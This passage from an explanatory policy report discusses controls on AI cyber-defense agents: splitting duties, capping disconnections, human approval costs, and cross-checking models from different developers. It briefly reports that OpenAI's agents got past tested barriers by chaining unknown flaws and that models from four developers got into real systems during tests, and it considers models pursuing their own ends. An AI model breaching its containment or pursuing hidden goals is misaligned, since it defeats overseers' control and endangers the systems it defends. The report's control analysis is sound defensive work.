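An agency could let one agent sort alerts and a different one change firewalls, so that neither could both hide an attack and open the way for it. It could also cap how many computers an agent may disconnect in an hour. Such limits work against all four kinds of capture, and they also restrain a dishonest minister, as long as the minister can't change them alone. But the software that enforces them has to be sound. OpenAI's agents got past barriers that the company had tested by combining previously unknown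 flaws. DIGIT reports that NCSC tells organizations to back up written instructions to an agent with technical controls.

### The price of waiting for a person

The NCSC's guidance distinguishes between systems in which people approve each action in advance, systems in which people watch and can intervene, and systems that run without human review. Approval in advance gives the most protection but takes the most time.

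If a center's agents propose 500 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the reviews take about 17 hours, or two people's shifts. If faster attacks raise the number to 5,000, the center needs about 21 people. Under that pressure, reviewers may approve whatever appears on the screen, as analysts seem to have done with Lavender's recommendations, reportedly spending about 20 seconds on each. If only the riskiest 5 percent of the 5,000 actions required approval, one person could review them in a little over eight hours. The center would then depend on whoever or whatever decided which actions were risky. Fixed rules about an action's reach and reversibility are safer for this than the agent's own judgment.

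Slow defense also harms people. Industry testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that attackers' agents would exploit slow patching, overworked security teams and human response times. The American National Academies expect recent advances in AI to favor attackers in the near term, because defensive work involves many systems and organizations and is harder to speed up. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

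This is a strong argument for letting agents carry out some responses without approval, but not all of them. Blocking one address for ten minutes does little harm if the agent is wrong, and waiting for approval could let an attack through. Disconnecting a hospital's computers can do as much harm as the attack, so a short delay for approval is easier to justify. Chismon, whose agency is building Cyber Shield, wrote that organizations can't wait for agents to protect them and should keep improving their security in the traditional way. Patching a flaw, for example, protects a machine from attacks on that flaw however quickly the attacker's software works.

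OpenAI expects staff to pause its own agents' activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which reverses the usual burden of proof. A research company can tolerate pausing an experiment, but if defenders pause their agents during an attack, something else has to take over. GAO's fallback matters for this reason, as does its option of keeping staff skilled in current security practices.

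### Agents from different developers

Buying agents from several developers protects best against a hidden loyalty, because someone who tampered with one company's model would have to tamper with another's too. It protects less against models that pursue their own ends. Models from four developers got into real systems during tests in the same summer, so this tendency is not limited to one company's models.

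An agency can use two different models to check each other, but requiring them to agree reduces one kind of error and increases another. Suppose each model would wrongly order a mass disconnection in 1 percent of cases and would miss a real attack in 10 percent, independently of the other. If both must agree, the risk of a wrongful disconnection falls to 0.01 percent, but the chance of missing an attack rises to 19 percent. The agency would do better to let either model raise an alarm and require both to agree before any drastic action. The benefit would be smaller if the two models tended to make the same errors.

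Each additional supplier also needs access, which gives intruders another way in. And a country may have few suppliers to choose from. RUSI, a British defense research institute, published a commentary arguing that Britain will need frontier AI companies' tools to meet the new standard of defense, and that the long-term problem for government and critical infrastructure is how to avoid becoming dependent on them. Using two American models would partly protect a British ministry from one developer's mistakes, but not from an American order like the one that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 in June.
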